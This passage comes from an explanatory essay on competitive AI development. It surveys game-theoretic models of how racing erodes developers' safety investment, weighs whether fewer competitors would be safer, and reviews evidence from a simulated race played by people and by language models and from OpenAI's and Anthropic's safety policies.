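The other is liability that falls on the developer that deploys, on top of the loss it shares with everyone else. In the winner-takes-all case, leading is worth 60 more than following. If the developer had a 30% chance of having to pay, a private liability of more than 200 would remove that advantage. (Tan's printed formula for the smallest sufficient liability gives zero when second place is worth nothing, which contradicts the payoffs behind it.) Since a developer can lose no more than it owns, it would have to put up the money beforehand, and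 Tan suggests escrow accounts or catastrophe bonds.

### How much safety to give up

Developers also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes the race is already on and works out how much safety each team will sacrifice. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu). It chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI first, and that AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

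A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A's capability is 0.3 higher than team B's, and both know it. If A took every precaution, B could win by letting its own safety fall just below 0.7. To stay ahead, A has to cut its safety until B would no longer gain by undercutting it. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate the result as

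winner's safety = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

where Δ (delta) is the gap in capability. With an enmity of 1, A's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With an enmity of 0.5, the chance falls to 40%. If enmity is 0.3 or less, A can afford complete safety.

Armstrong and his colleagues also found that knowing more can make the race more dangerous, which they call "the curse of too much information". Their equations give these chances of disaster for two teams:

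| What each team knows | Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks, and two teams that know they are evenly matched have the most to gain from skimping on safety. A team that doesn't know where it stands has neither of these reasons to take risks. But shared knowledge can also reveal that one team is far enough ahead to be careful without losing, which is why it is safer than private knowledge in the right-hand column. Outsiders score companies' public models every month, so companies can hardly be completely ignorant of where they stand, and the comparison between private and shared knowledge matters more.

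Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, tested how far this finding depends on the side with the best score always winning. They gave the weaker side a chance of winning and varied how "decisive" the race was, meaning how much a small lead improves the odds. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time when their measure of decisiveness is 1 and 99% when it is 50. Shared knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In other races, the benefit of discovering a large gap outweighed the harm of discovering a small one. They quote Albert Einstein, who wrote that he would have "done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

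A large gap between competitors can also be dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, a moderately hostile state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up. But when hostility is high, a wider gap raises the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that work.

Enmity is easier to change than capability. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits, so that losing the race is less bad for them. Bova and colleagues show that this has the same effect as lowering enmity. Suppose every developer pledges half of its winnings to causes it likes somewhat less than its own profits (in their terms, a "donation enmity" of 0.4). With an enmity of 1 and a capability gap of 0.3, the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 52%. However, a company with an overwhelmingly powerful AI might be able to break its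 promise. Bova and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that developers have so much to gain from the clause that they have good reason to look for binding commitments.

### The least careful developer

In Armstrong and his colleagues' model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes instead that every developer ends up with a working system and that the least restricted one determines the danger. In this model, loosening the restrictions on a system makes it stronger, but loosening them past a threshold that nobody knows in advance destroys everyone.

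If the overall risk depends only on the loosest system, a developer that is stricter than its rivals can loosen its restrictions to their level without adding danger. Doing so improves its chance of winning, so it has no reason to stay strict. In any stable outcome, all developers are equally reckless, and the one that cares most about winning, relative to how much it fears a catastrophe, determines how reckless they are.

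Polborn works through a case in which danger rises in proportion to looseness and every developer would lose at least ten times as much in a catastrophe as it would gain by winning. If two developers value winning at a hundredth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, and a system that is 10% stronger wins 57% of the time, the safest stable outcome has a catastrophe risk of about 0.7%. If one of them is replaced by a developer that values winning at a tenth of the loss, the risk rises to about 6.7%, and the remaining cautious developer accepts the higher risk. If the stronger system also wins 95% of the time instead of 57%, the risk is about 42%.

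These are only the best outcomes the model allows, because a race with no restrictions is always stable too. Real developers may be less ready to match their rivals. OpenAI delayed training runs after the July attack without waiting for other companies to do the same. But one delay after an embarrassing accident is little evidence of how long a company would accept falling behind.

### Racing because rivals are less careful

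Many developers say they must lead because somebody worse would otherwise. Tan cites Amodei's argument that being at the frontier gives Anthropic influence over the industry's safety standards, and Musk's description of xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has presented American leadership as protection against authoritarian AI.

Tan calls the value of preventing a rival's accident the "saviour premium". It equals the cost of a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the developer's chance of building a safe AI and its rival's. Suppose a developer thinks its AI has a 70% chance of being safe and its rival's has 65%. If a catastrophe costs 1,000, the premium is 50, which raises the advantage of leading over following from 60 to 110. This developer would want to go first even if the prize were worthless or shared equally, because it would still want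 to prevent its rival's accident. The worse it expects a catastrophe to be, the more reason it has to hurry.

A developer may be right that it is more careful than its rivals. Suppose its winning would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 35% to 30%, provided it didn't make anyone else hurry. Two rivals cannot both be the more careful one, though, and each knows its own precautions much better than the other's. Joining a race also makes it closer. In Armstrong's model with an enmity of 1, a new entrant that cuts the leader's margin from 0.3 to 0.15 raises the chance of disaster from 70% to 85%. That 15-point increase is larger than the five-point reduction expected from the entrant's extra care.

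Even a developer that sincerely wants to prevent a catastrophe does better if nobody races. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000, the developer loses 240 on average by racing alone and nothing if both it and its rival wait. The argument for leading therefore depends on the rival being certain, or nearly certain, to race.

### When pacing can last

Real developers can watch one another and change speed, so a company that slows down may lead its rival to slow down too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published less than two weeks after the September endorsements, models this interaction. Two companies continuously choose how fast to advance, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that neither controls. A disaster can happen only while the leading company's capability is ahead of safety, and it would permanently end both companies' profits. Pacing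 in this model means advancing exactly as fast as safety does.

Suppose that a company's own progress at full speed makes its profits grow by 40% a year, and its rival's progress at full speed shrinks them by 20% a year. Safety advances at half of full speed. Profits then grow by 20% a year if both companies race and by 10% if both pace. If the danger is the same however far capability is ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give three ranges:

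- When the risk of disaster while ahead of safety is below 10% a year, pacing cannot last. It gives up more growth than the danger is worth to the companies.
- Between 10% and 20% a year, pacing and racing can both last. The companies would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- Above 20% a year, pacing can last and endless racing cannot, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never did.

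The middle range works much like an assurance game. The thresholds are alarmingly high because these companies count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that any concern for the rest of society would make pacing easier to sustain. Better safety research would also help, because companies could pace at a higher speed and so give up less. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed, the thresholds would fall to 5% and 10%.

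In the middle range, each company can deter the other from racing by threatening to race from then on if it does. The threat works only if cheating is discovered. Companies test and use new models internally before releasing them, and during that time a rival may not know how far they have got. If both companies had agreed to move at half of full speed so that safety could keep up, one that secretly raced for a year would gain six months of full-speed progress on the other. The other could not close that gap by starting to race once it found out.

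Pacing can survive more secrecy when the danger is greater. If the companies discount future profits by 25% a year, the longest delay in revealing progress that pacing can survive is about eight months when the risk is 11% a year, and about four years when it is 15%. Below the lower risk threshold, pacing would fail even with complete openness. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could commit to revealing internal progress, for example by letting an evaluator such as METR work inside them.

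This result is compatible with the curse of too much information because the two models concern different kinds of knowledge. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and then choose their safety level once, so news of a close rival can only alarm them. Fudenberg and Koh's companies learn whether a rival is keeping to its pace, and they can respond. Inspections could reveal both kinds of information, so inspectors might do better to report whether a company has kept to a limit than to publish how capable its models are.

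Openness does not always prevent a race. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study companies that cannot restart once they stop, and that may suspect a rival will never stop. When that suspicion is strong, rational companies race until disaster comes. When it is moderate, faster news about the rival can make things worse, because each company is tempted to wait to see the other stop first.

### When the assumptions change

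Most of these models have a single winner. If several companies can profit from similar AI systems, as they do now, second place is worth something and the pressure to race is weaker than in the example. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives the second country a positive payoff and finds that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived costs of AGI exceed the advantage of being first. Recursive self-improvement could increase the pressure to race by turning a small lead into a permanent one. Developers have to act before anyone knows how much second place will be worth, so their beliefs about it matter as much as the truth.

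The trade-off between speed and safety is also less fixed than it is in these models. In Armstrong's model, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, which leaves out safety work that speeds up development enough to make up for the time it takes. Tan assumes that safety improves simply with time spent on research, while Fudenberg and Koh assume that it improves at the same rate whatever the companies do. If researchers can learn to control powerful AI systems only by studying them, waiting to build them improves safety less than it does in either model.

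The example also assumed that the total risk is 30% whether one developer races or both do. Suppose instead that each developer's system carries a separate 30% risk, so the combined risk is 51% if both race. If a catastrophe is a loss of 1,000, a developer whose rival races loses about 496 by racing and 300 by waiting. Waiting is also better if the rival waits, so neither developer needs assurance that the other will wait. If a catastrophe is a loss of only 100, a developer whose rival races still does better by waiting (a loss of 30 rather than about 37). But a developer whose rival waits does better by racing, so each hopes the other will wait.

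Emery-Xu and colleagues found, however, that once states are racing, the race is more dangerous if the loser can cause a disaster too. The more the loser affects the overall danger, the less each side gains from its own precautions, so both take fewer.

Finally, real developers disagree about the risk, unlike those in the example, and they have no reliable way to settle the disagreement. During the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, the physicist Arthur Compton was willing to continue only if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below about three in a million. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the scientists had chosen the right model. Estimates for AI differ widely. Tan cites estimates of about 20% from Amodei and Musk for a catastrophic failure, and a median of 5% among AI researchers for extremely bad outcomes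 such as extinction.

Suppose one developer in the example thinks the risk is 30% and the other thinks it is 3%, and both agree that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000. The optimist expects to gain 57 by racing alone and 8.5 if both race. It would rather both race than both wait, so it will refuse an agreement to wait even if it fully trusts its rival. The pessimist knows this and races too, because it expects to lose 275 by racing and 300 by waiting. Inspections would not help, because the optimist does not want to wait. It would wait only if new evidence raised its estimate of the risk or a rule forced it to.

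## Would fewer competitors make development safer?

A government that wanted to weaken the race could license only a few frontier developers, or merge them into one joint project, without limiting how fast they work. Competition policy usually aims for more competitors. Whether AI is an exception depends on what the companies are competing for and on who suffers when something goes wrong.

### Sharing a fixed pool of resources

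*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety delays AGI but lowers the risk that it causes a catastrophe once it arrives. In the model, when more companies split the same total resources, they put a larger share of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous when it does.

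A simplified example shows why. The first company to build AGI wins a prize worth 100 if the system is safe. If there is a catastrophe, every company loses 100, whoever caused it. The risk of catastrophe is half the share of its resources that the winner spends on speed, so a company that spends 60% on speed builds a system with a 30% risk. If the whole industry spent everything on speed, AGI would take two years on average. Companies discount the future by 25% a year. The table shows what happens when each company makes its best choice.

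| Companies | Share spent on speed | Average wait for AGI | Conditional catastrophe risk | Risk if every company's resources double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 5.5 years | 18.3% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 46% | 4.3 years | 23.2% | 22.4% |
| 3 | 50% | 4.0 years | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 6 | 54% | 3.7 years | 26.9% | 27.7% |

A company with no rivals loses only time by developing AI carefully. Competition weakens the incentive to be careful, because a rival may get the rewards first or cause a catastrophe that harms the careful company too. The more of the industry its rivals control, the less a company gains from being careful.

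Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues also find that companies expect to gain from the arrival of AGI only if there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, they expect to lose but race anyway. In the example the critical number is three, where each company has a 25% chance of winning the prize safely and faces a 25% chance of catastrophe. With six companies, each expects to win 12 and lose 27. A company that quit would give up its chance of the prize but still face most of the danger, because the other five would carry on. Dziuda gave the same explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. Her co-author Bueno de Mesquita added that companies in this position may support regulation out of self-interest, since a rule that applied to everyone would relieve the pressure to keep up.

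Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the conditional risk below the critical size and raise it above. A company choosing its speed compares winning now with letting the race continue. Below the critical size, it expects to gain if the race continues. Extra resources bring that gain closer and so make it more valuable, which leaves the company less desperate to win at once and willing to spend a larger share on safety. Above the critical size, the company expects a loss if the race continues, and extra resources bring that loss closer, so winning before somebody else does becomes more urgent.

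A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with one or two developers and help in a crowded one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. But support that lowers conditional risk can still increase the danger in the near future. Doubling the single company's resources in the example cuts its conditional risk from 18.3% to 15.5%, but it also shortens the average wait from 5.5 years to 3.2. As a result, the chance of a catastrophe within three years rises from about 7.7% to 9.3%.

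Two of the remedies the economists study don't change the number of private companies. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and carefully, its rivals have less to fear from letting the race continue, so they slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A government could also add a competitor that puts safety first, offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private developers to take more care. UChicago Harris mentions Switzerland as a country moving towards such a model. The economists find that these policies, like consolidation, help only in some environments. For example, a public developer that fell far behind would give its rivals little reason to change their behaviour.

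### When two is the worst number

One of the three economists, Polborn, had reached a different result on his own a year earlier. In his model of the least careful developer, a single developer has no reason to take risks, while risk is highest with two developers and falls with each additional one. In his example where the keenest developer values winning at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe, his formula gives a risk of 6.7% with two developers, 5.2% with four and 2.6% with ten, so merging four companies into two would increase the risk.

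In Polborn's model, a developer gains less by loosening its restrictions when it has nine rivals than when it has one, because a slightly stronger system is less likely to beat them all. Its loss in a catastrophe stays the same because, as Polborn puts it, "dead is dead". The model assumes that every developer gets a working system and that caution uses no money or computing power. In the later model, only one company wins, and safety takes resources that could have gone to speed. Current AI companies sell rival products side by side, as in Polborn's model, but must choose between uses of scarce computing power, as in the later one. The evidence that danger rises steadily from two companies to ten is therefore weaker than the evidence that rivalry itself adds danger.

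In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh show that if two companies can see each other's decisions immediately, the technology always advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it. They assume that a rival's progress never weakens a company's reason to advance, so the last company still developing has at least as much reason to continue as it would alone.

More developers may also mean more separate chances of a fatal mistake. If each developer's system carried an independent 5% risk of catastrophe, the combined risk would be 5% with one developer, 14% with three and 26% with six. Developers who use similar methods probably make similar mistakes, which would make the increase smaller.

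### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to separate the reasons for racing. Gan considers three developers during a "takeoff", the period from when AI automates the engineering of AI systems to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. In the main scenario, which comes from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

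Gan measures the pressure to race by asking how much danger an extra month's delay must remove before a developer will accept it. He calls this amount a hurdle, and gives it as

hurdle = r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers and r is the monthly discount rate. The share of the industry's value that goes to the winner is π, and κ (kappa) measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning. With Gan's numbers, a developer that arrives a year before a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds.

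| Source of pressure | Term in the formula | Size, in % a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting: profits are worth more if they come sooner | r | 0.25 |
| Shared hazard: each developer counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Contest: arriving early takes the prize from rivals | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5 |

The total is about 8.3% a month. These percentages refer to cumulative hazard, a running total of danger. A cumulative hazard of 12% corresponds to about an 11% probability of catastrophe. If all three developers had to move at the same speed, hurrying could not change who won, and each would take the whole danger into account. Their joint hurdle would be only 0.25%, so they would accept far more delay.

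| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three developers under a common speed rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
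| The same rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan chose the size of the contest term, κ, rather than measuring it. He set it so that three developers spend half of their computing power on capability, the share he assumed for a race. Discounting and shared hazard supply only 0.75% of the 8.3% needed to explain that split, so the contest must supply the rest. The contest's share of the extra risk from racing, compared with a common rule, also depends on the order of the calculation. It is 91% if the contest is removed first and 39% if the shared hazard is removed first, for an average of 65%. If full speed carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%.

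Below a full-speed risk of about 12%, no value of κ produces the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although Gan points out that the risk from a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general estimate. The breakdown is therefore most useful to people who already think fast development is very dangerous. Gan also leaves out the income developers earn during the takeoff and does not let them change speed in response to one another.

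Removing one of three developers lowers the risk from 75% to 53%, while a common rule for all three lowers it to 6%. By Gan's formula, a single developer would have the same low hurdle as the group under a common rule, so a government could in principle get the caution of a monopoly without creating one. But reaching 6% requires an almost complete halt to capability research and a takeoff of nearly six years. If the delay is limited to 12 months, most of the benefit disappears.

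These results assume that the total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of developers. If each new developer instead adds a fixed amount of danger, developers may slow down as their number grows, but Gan finds that the total risk still rises in every case he tests, from one developer to five.

Open publication is another way to weaken the race without closing companies. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, because each developer's research would advance all of them. In Gan's model, they would then slow to the pace a common rule would set. If companies delayed publishing or kept some research private, part of the race would return. Gan doesn't account for foreign rivals using the findings too. Immediate and complete sharing would also remove much of the commercial reason to do the research, so companies are unlikely to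 volunteer for it.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 under which six companies promised safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. In the model, the accord does not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much by hurrying, but it could lower the risk by increasing safety work. If every developer raised the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. Developers would also race harder, raising the share they use for capability from 50% to 75% and leaving less for customers. With the same share for safety and a common speed rule, the risk would be about 4%. Gan does not model how well the audits work, so they could lower the risk more than these figures suggest if they caught dangerous systems before anyone used them.

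He is also less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues about commitment by one company. If one of three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their capability spending only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would achieve. Slowing only to 10% would still lower the risk to 68%. If one developer slows very slightly, its rivals slow down too when the prize is more than three times the value that each developer keeps no matter who wins, and they speed up when the prize is smaller.

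### Where competition makes products safer

The businesses that buy AI face different incentives. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses. For example, travel agencies use a chatbot to answer customers, and the chatbot may give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents lose the agencies money and damage their reputations, so they pay for extra safety training, and the provider can charge more for a safer model.

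An agency that has fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. This raises its own profit, but moving customers between agencies adds nothing to the industry's total profit. Competing agencies therefore invest more in safety than they would if they jointly chose the most profitable level, so business stealing favours safety here. Suppose five agencies sell services with a similarity of 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1, and doubling the safety data halves the avoidable cost of accidents. By his formulas, each agency uses about 53% more safety data than would maximise their joint profit, if the provider does little safety training of its own.

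More agencies do not always mean more safety, because each has fewer customers in a crowded market and so saves less money by preventing accidents. In the same example, each agency uses about 17% less safety data when there are five agencies than when there are two. When there are very many buyers, the provider's own safety work becomes more important, and it increases with the number of buyers because one improvement serves them all.

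In Tsoy's model, the company most like a frontier developer is the provider, which may invest too little in safety. Its safety work benefits every buyer, but it must bargain with each one separately and collects only part of the value. The model has only one provider, so it cannot show whether competition between frontier developers would help.

Tsoy's findings are compatible with those of Gan and Bueno de Mesquita because the harms they study are so different. A careful travel agency can win customers from a rival whose chatbot gives bad advice, but a catastrophe that ruins the whole industry leaves no customers to reward the careful company. The agencies also sell their services year after year, while the developers compete for a prize that goes mainly to whoever arrives early. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that extra safety training does not make a model less useful.

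*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, partly because safety is hard to separate from product quality. But it also argues that frontier developers neglect research on catastrophic risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are spread out, delayed or hard to trace.

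The same company can be in both situations at once. OpenAI sells models to businesses that will switch suppliers if the models are unreliable, and it also races to build more capable ones. A merger of frontier developers might reduce the danger from the race, but it would also leave those businesses with fewer suppliers to choose from. A rule aimed at the most dangerous training runs would interfere much less with the pressure to make reliable products.

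### What concentration would cost

A monopolist has no rivals to outrun, but other people still suffer most of the harm from its mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a monopolist releases AI at the right time for society only if its share of the harm matches its share of the benefit. For example, a monopolist that would have to pay for a tenth of the damage from an unsafe system has the right incentives if it also keeps a tenth of the value the system creates. If it keeps a fifth, it has too much reason to release early. Weak competition makes early release more likely, since a monopolist can raise its prices and keep more of the value.

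Choi and his colleagues also find that competition sometimes makes companies too slow. In their model of two companies, each may delay its release to learn from the other's whether the technology is safe. This can happen when internal tests are unreliable and the two systems are so similar that a fault in one probably means a fault in the other. When tests are good, similarity instead makes a hasty release more likely, because a company whose own system is safe can expect its rival's to be safe too, and so has more to gain from being first. In the model, a company can withdraw an unsafe system before it does more harm, so the results apply better to faulty products than to an irreversible loss of control.

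Monopoly pricing would also keep useful AI from some people. Suppose a service costs $15 a month per user to provide, and ten people value it at $10, $20, $30, up to $100 a month. A monopolist that charges everyone the same price makes the most profit at $60, where five people buy. Competition could push the price close to $15, and nine people would buy. The four who miss out under the monopoly would each have paid more than the $15 it costs to serve them. A regulator could cap the price, but it would need to know the company's costs and allow for the cost of research that might fail.

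Concentration would also reduce the variety of safety methods. If three developers each try a different method of controlling their models, and each method has an independent 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 78%. With one developer and one method, it is 40%. The same arithmetic makes separate developers dangerous when any single mistake could be fatal, because each developer adds to the chance that someone makes one. A single project could still test several methods in competing teams, though its managers would decide which methods to fund.

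If most hospitals and banks relied on one AI system, a fault in it could disrupt all of them at once. Choi and his colleagues see this danger even in an industry with a few systems. A single project would have fewer systems to protect from theft and more money to do it. But Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* notes that a single project might also provoke larger and earlier attacks, and that a government could help several projects improve their security without merging them. The essay reaches no conclusion about the overall effect on security.

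The political objection is harder to answer with better management. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that people who ask whether humans can control AI should also ask who will control those humans. In his scenario, governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals give AI companies special legal treatment. The companies absorb much of the economy, and security concerns then lead them to partner with the state. Once other businesses and countries depend on their systems, the companies can punish an opponent by cutting off access, much as a national strike can stop a country from working. Carvalho considers competition policy a critical tool for preventing this.

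He presents the scenario as an unlikely extreme, and it requires the leading companies to be hard to catch. Public models from several companies have similar scores today, but a merger or a licensing system could make it harder for competitors to catch up. More competitors would not remove every danger he describes. For example, if AI made workers unnecessary, the rich and powerful would have less reason to support public education or democratic rights, however many AI companies there were.

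*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* raises a similar worry about a joint project, which would face no Western competitor, would work closely with the American government and might give the rest of the world less access to advanced AI. How much this should count against the project depends partly on what would happen without it. If recursive self-improvement would let one private company pull far ahead, power would be concentrated anyway, perhaps with weaker legal checks than a public project would have. If the leading companies would instead stay close together, merging them would remove a real protection against this. A common limit on speed would keep the companies separate, but the body that enforced it would gain power over all of them.

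## What evidence is there that competition erodes safety?

Formal models show why a developer might cut safety work in a close race, but not whether real people or companies behave this way. Researchers have begun to test this directly, but much of the evidence so far comes from small games, what companies choose to publish about themselves, and expert opinion.

### People in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each earned 1 unit of money if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. From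 the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize equally.

A winner who had made unsafe choices also risked a "setback", which wiped out all their earnings from the race. Losing players did not face this risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

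The main regressions, which estimate how strongly each factor goes with an unsafe choice, cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Before collecting any data, the researchers had publicly registered their predictions, so that they could not pick the most striking results afterwards. They expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk, which they measured with a choice of gambles, to predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time at both levels. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64%. (One caption in the paper has this difference the wrong way round.)

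The size of the prize may explain why the higher risk made so little difference. Against an opponent who is always safe, one unsafe choice is enough to win. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who makes one unsafe choice has a 10% chance of a setback and can expect about 99 units. With a maximum risk of 60%, the player can expect about 103. Two players who are always safe get 59 each, so both groups had nearly the same incentive to take at least one risk.

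Fernández Domingos and Han then ran an exploratory analysis, which is more likely than a planned test to pick up coincidences. They found that players were more likely to be unsafe just after their opponent had been. For a player who had just been safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 83%, enough to turn a 50% chance into 65%. The method they had registered in advance, which accounts for some pairs being less safe than others throughout, gave an increase of about 33%, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

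The link with falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often after a round in which both had been safe, but this result is statistically significant in only one of the two fullest regressions. After their own unsafe move, players who were behind were estimated to be slightly less likely to choose the unsafe option. The researchers also warn that each choice depends on everything that has happened in the race so far, so these patterns do not prove that one move caused the next.

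Setbacks in the experiment hurt only the reckless player, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm others. If one player's unsafe choices could have wiped out both players' earnings, they might have been more cautious, or they might have decided that caution was pointless against a reckless opponent.

Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play came from competition and how much from the higher pay in each round. Earlier experiments on contests offer some help. Fernández Domingos and Han summarise them as showing that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the reward, though the results vary with the rules.

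### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, a team that included both of those researchers had language models play the same game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with the human players over the first five rounds.

| Player | Share of choices that were unsafe |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
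| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

All the players faced the same rules and rewards, so the structure of a race does not by itself determine how safely players behave. The same study gives another reason for caution about formal models. A theoretical model of the game, run with its standard settings, predicted rates of unsafe play of about 99%, 98% and 2% at the three levels of risk, but people's behavior changed far less with the risk.

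GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe almost as often as people were, but it behaved differently. The opponent's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did, but it predicted little of what the model did. The models were also very sensitive to their instructions. When the researchers changed the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very bold, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's attitudes to risk were almost unrelated to how they played.

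Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither became steadily less safe as the number of rivals grew. These results are weak evidence about whether fewer AI companies would be safer, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions.

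It is unclear whether the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the seven. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. The seven models may have understood more, but making sensible-looking moves doesn't prove that they did.

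The study is therefore useful mainly to people simulating AI races with language models, since their results could depend heavily on which model they pick. It is poor evidence about companies, which have shareholders, regulators and employees who can resign.

### What companies write about their rivals

Some evidence about real developers comes from their safety frameworks, the published policies that describe which dangerous capabilities a company looks for and what safeguards it will use. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more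 protective", presumably than its rival's.

The clause was still current in early September 2026. OpenAI said in August that it was preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version on September 1.

In Polborn's model of the least careful developer, a cautious company relaxes its restrictions until they are as loose as its rival's. OpenAI's last condition would stop it from going that far, but it could still loosen its restrictions. The clause is evidence that OpenAI thinks it might have to do so, but an outsider cannot tell from it how readily the company would.

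Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* once included a promise to stop training if its models reached a certain level of capability and the company could not be sure they would be safe. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive said it made little sense to make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

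This is unusually direct evidence, because a leading developer weakened a safety promise and gave competition as a reason. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic gave up a promise about the future and kept its existing safeguards. The new policy also added regular reports on the overall risk from the company's models. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone involved in the change, says that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Anthropic's explanation also deserves some scepticism, because blaming rivals makes a company look better than admitting that it found a promise too burdensome.

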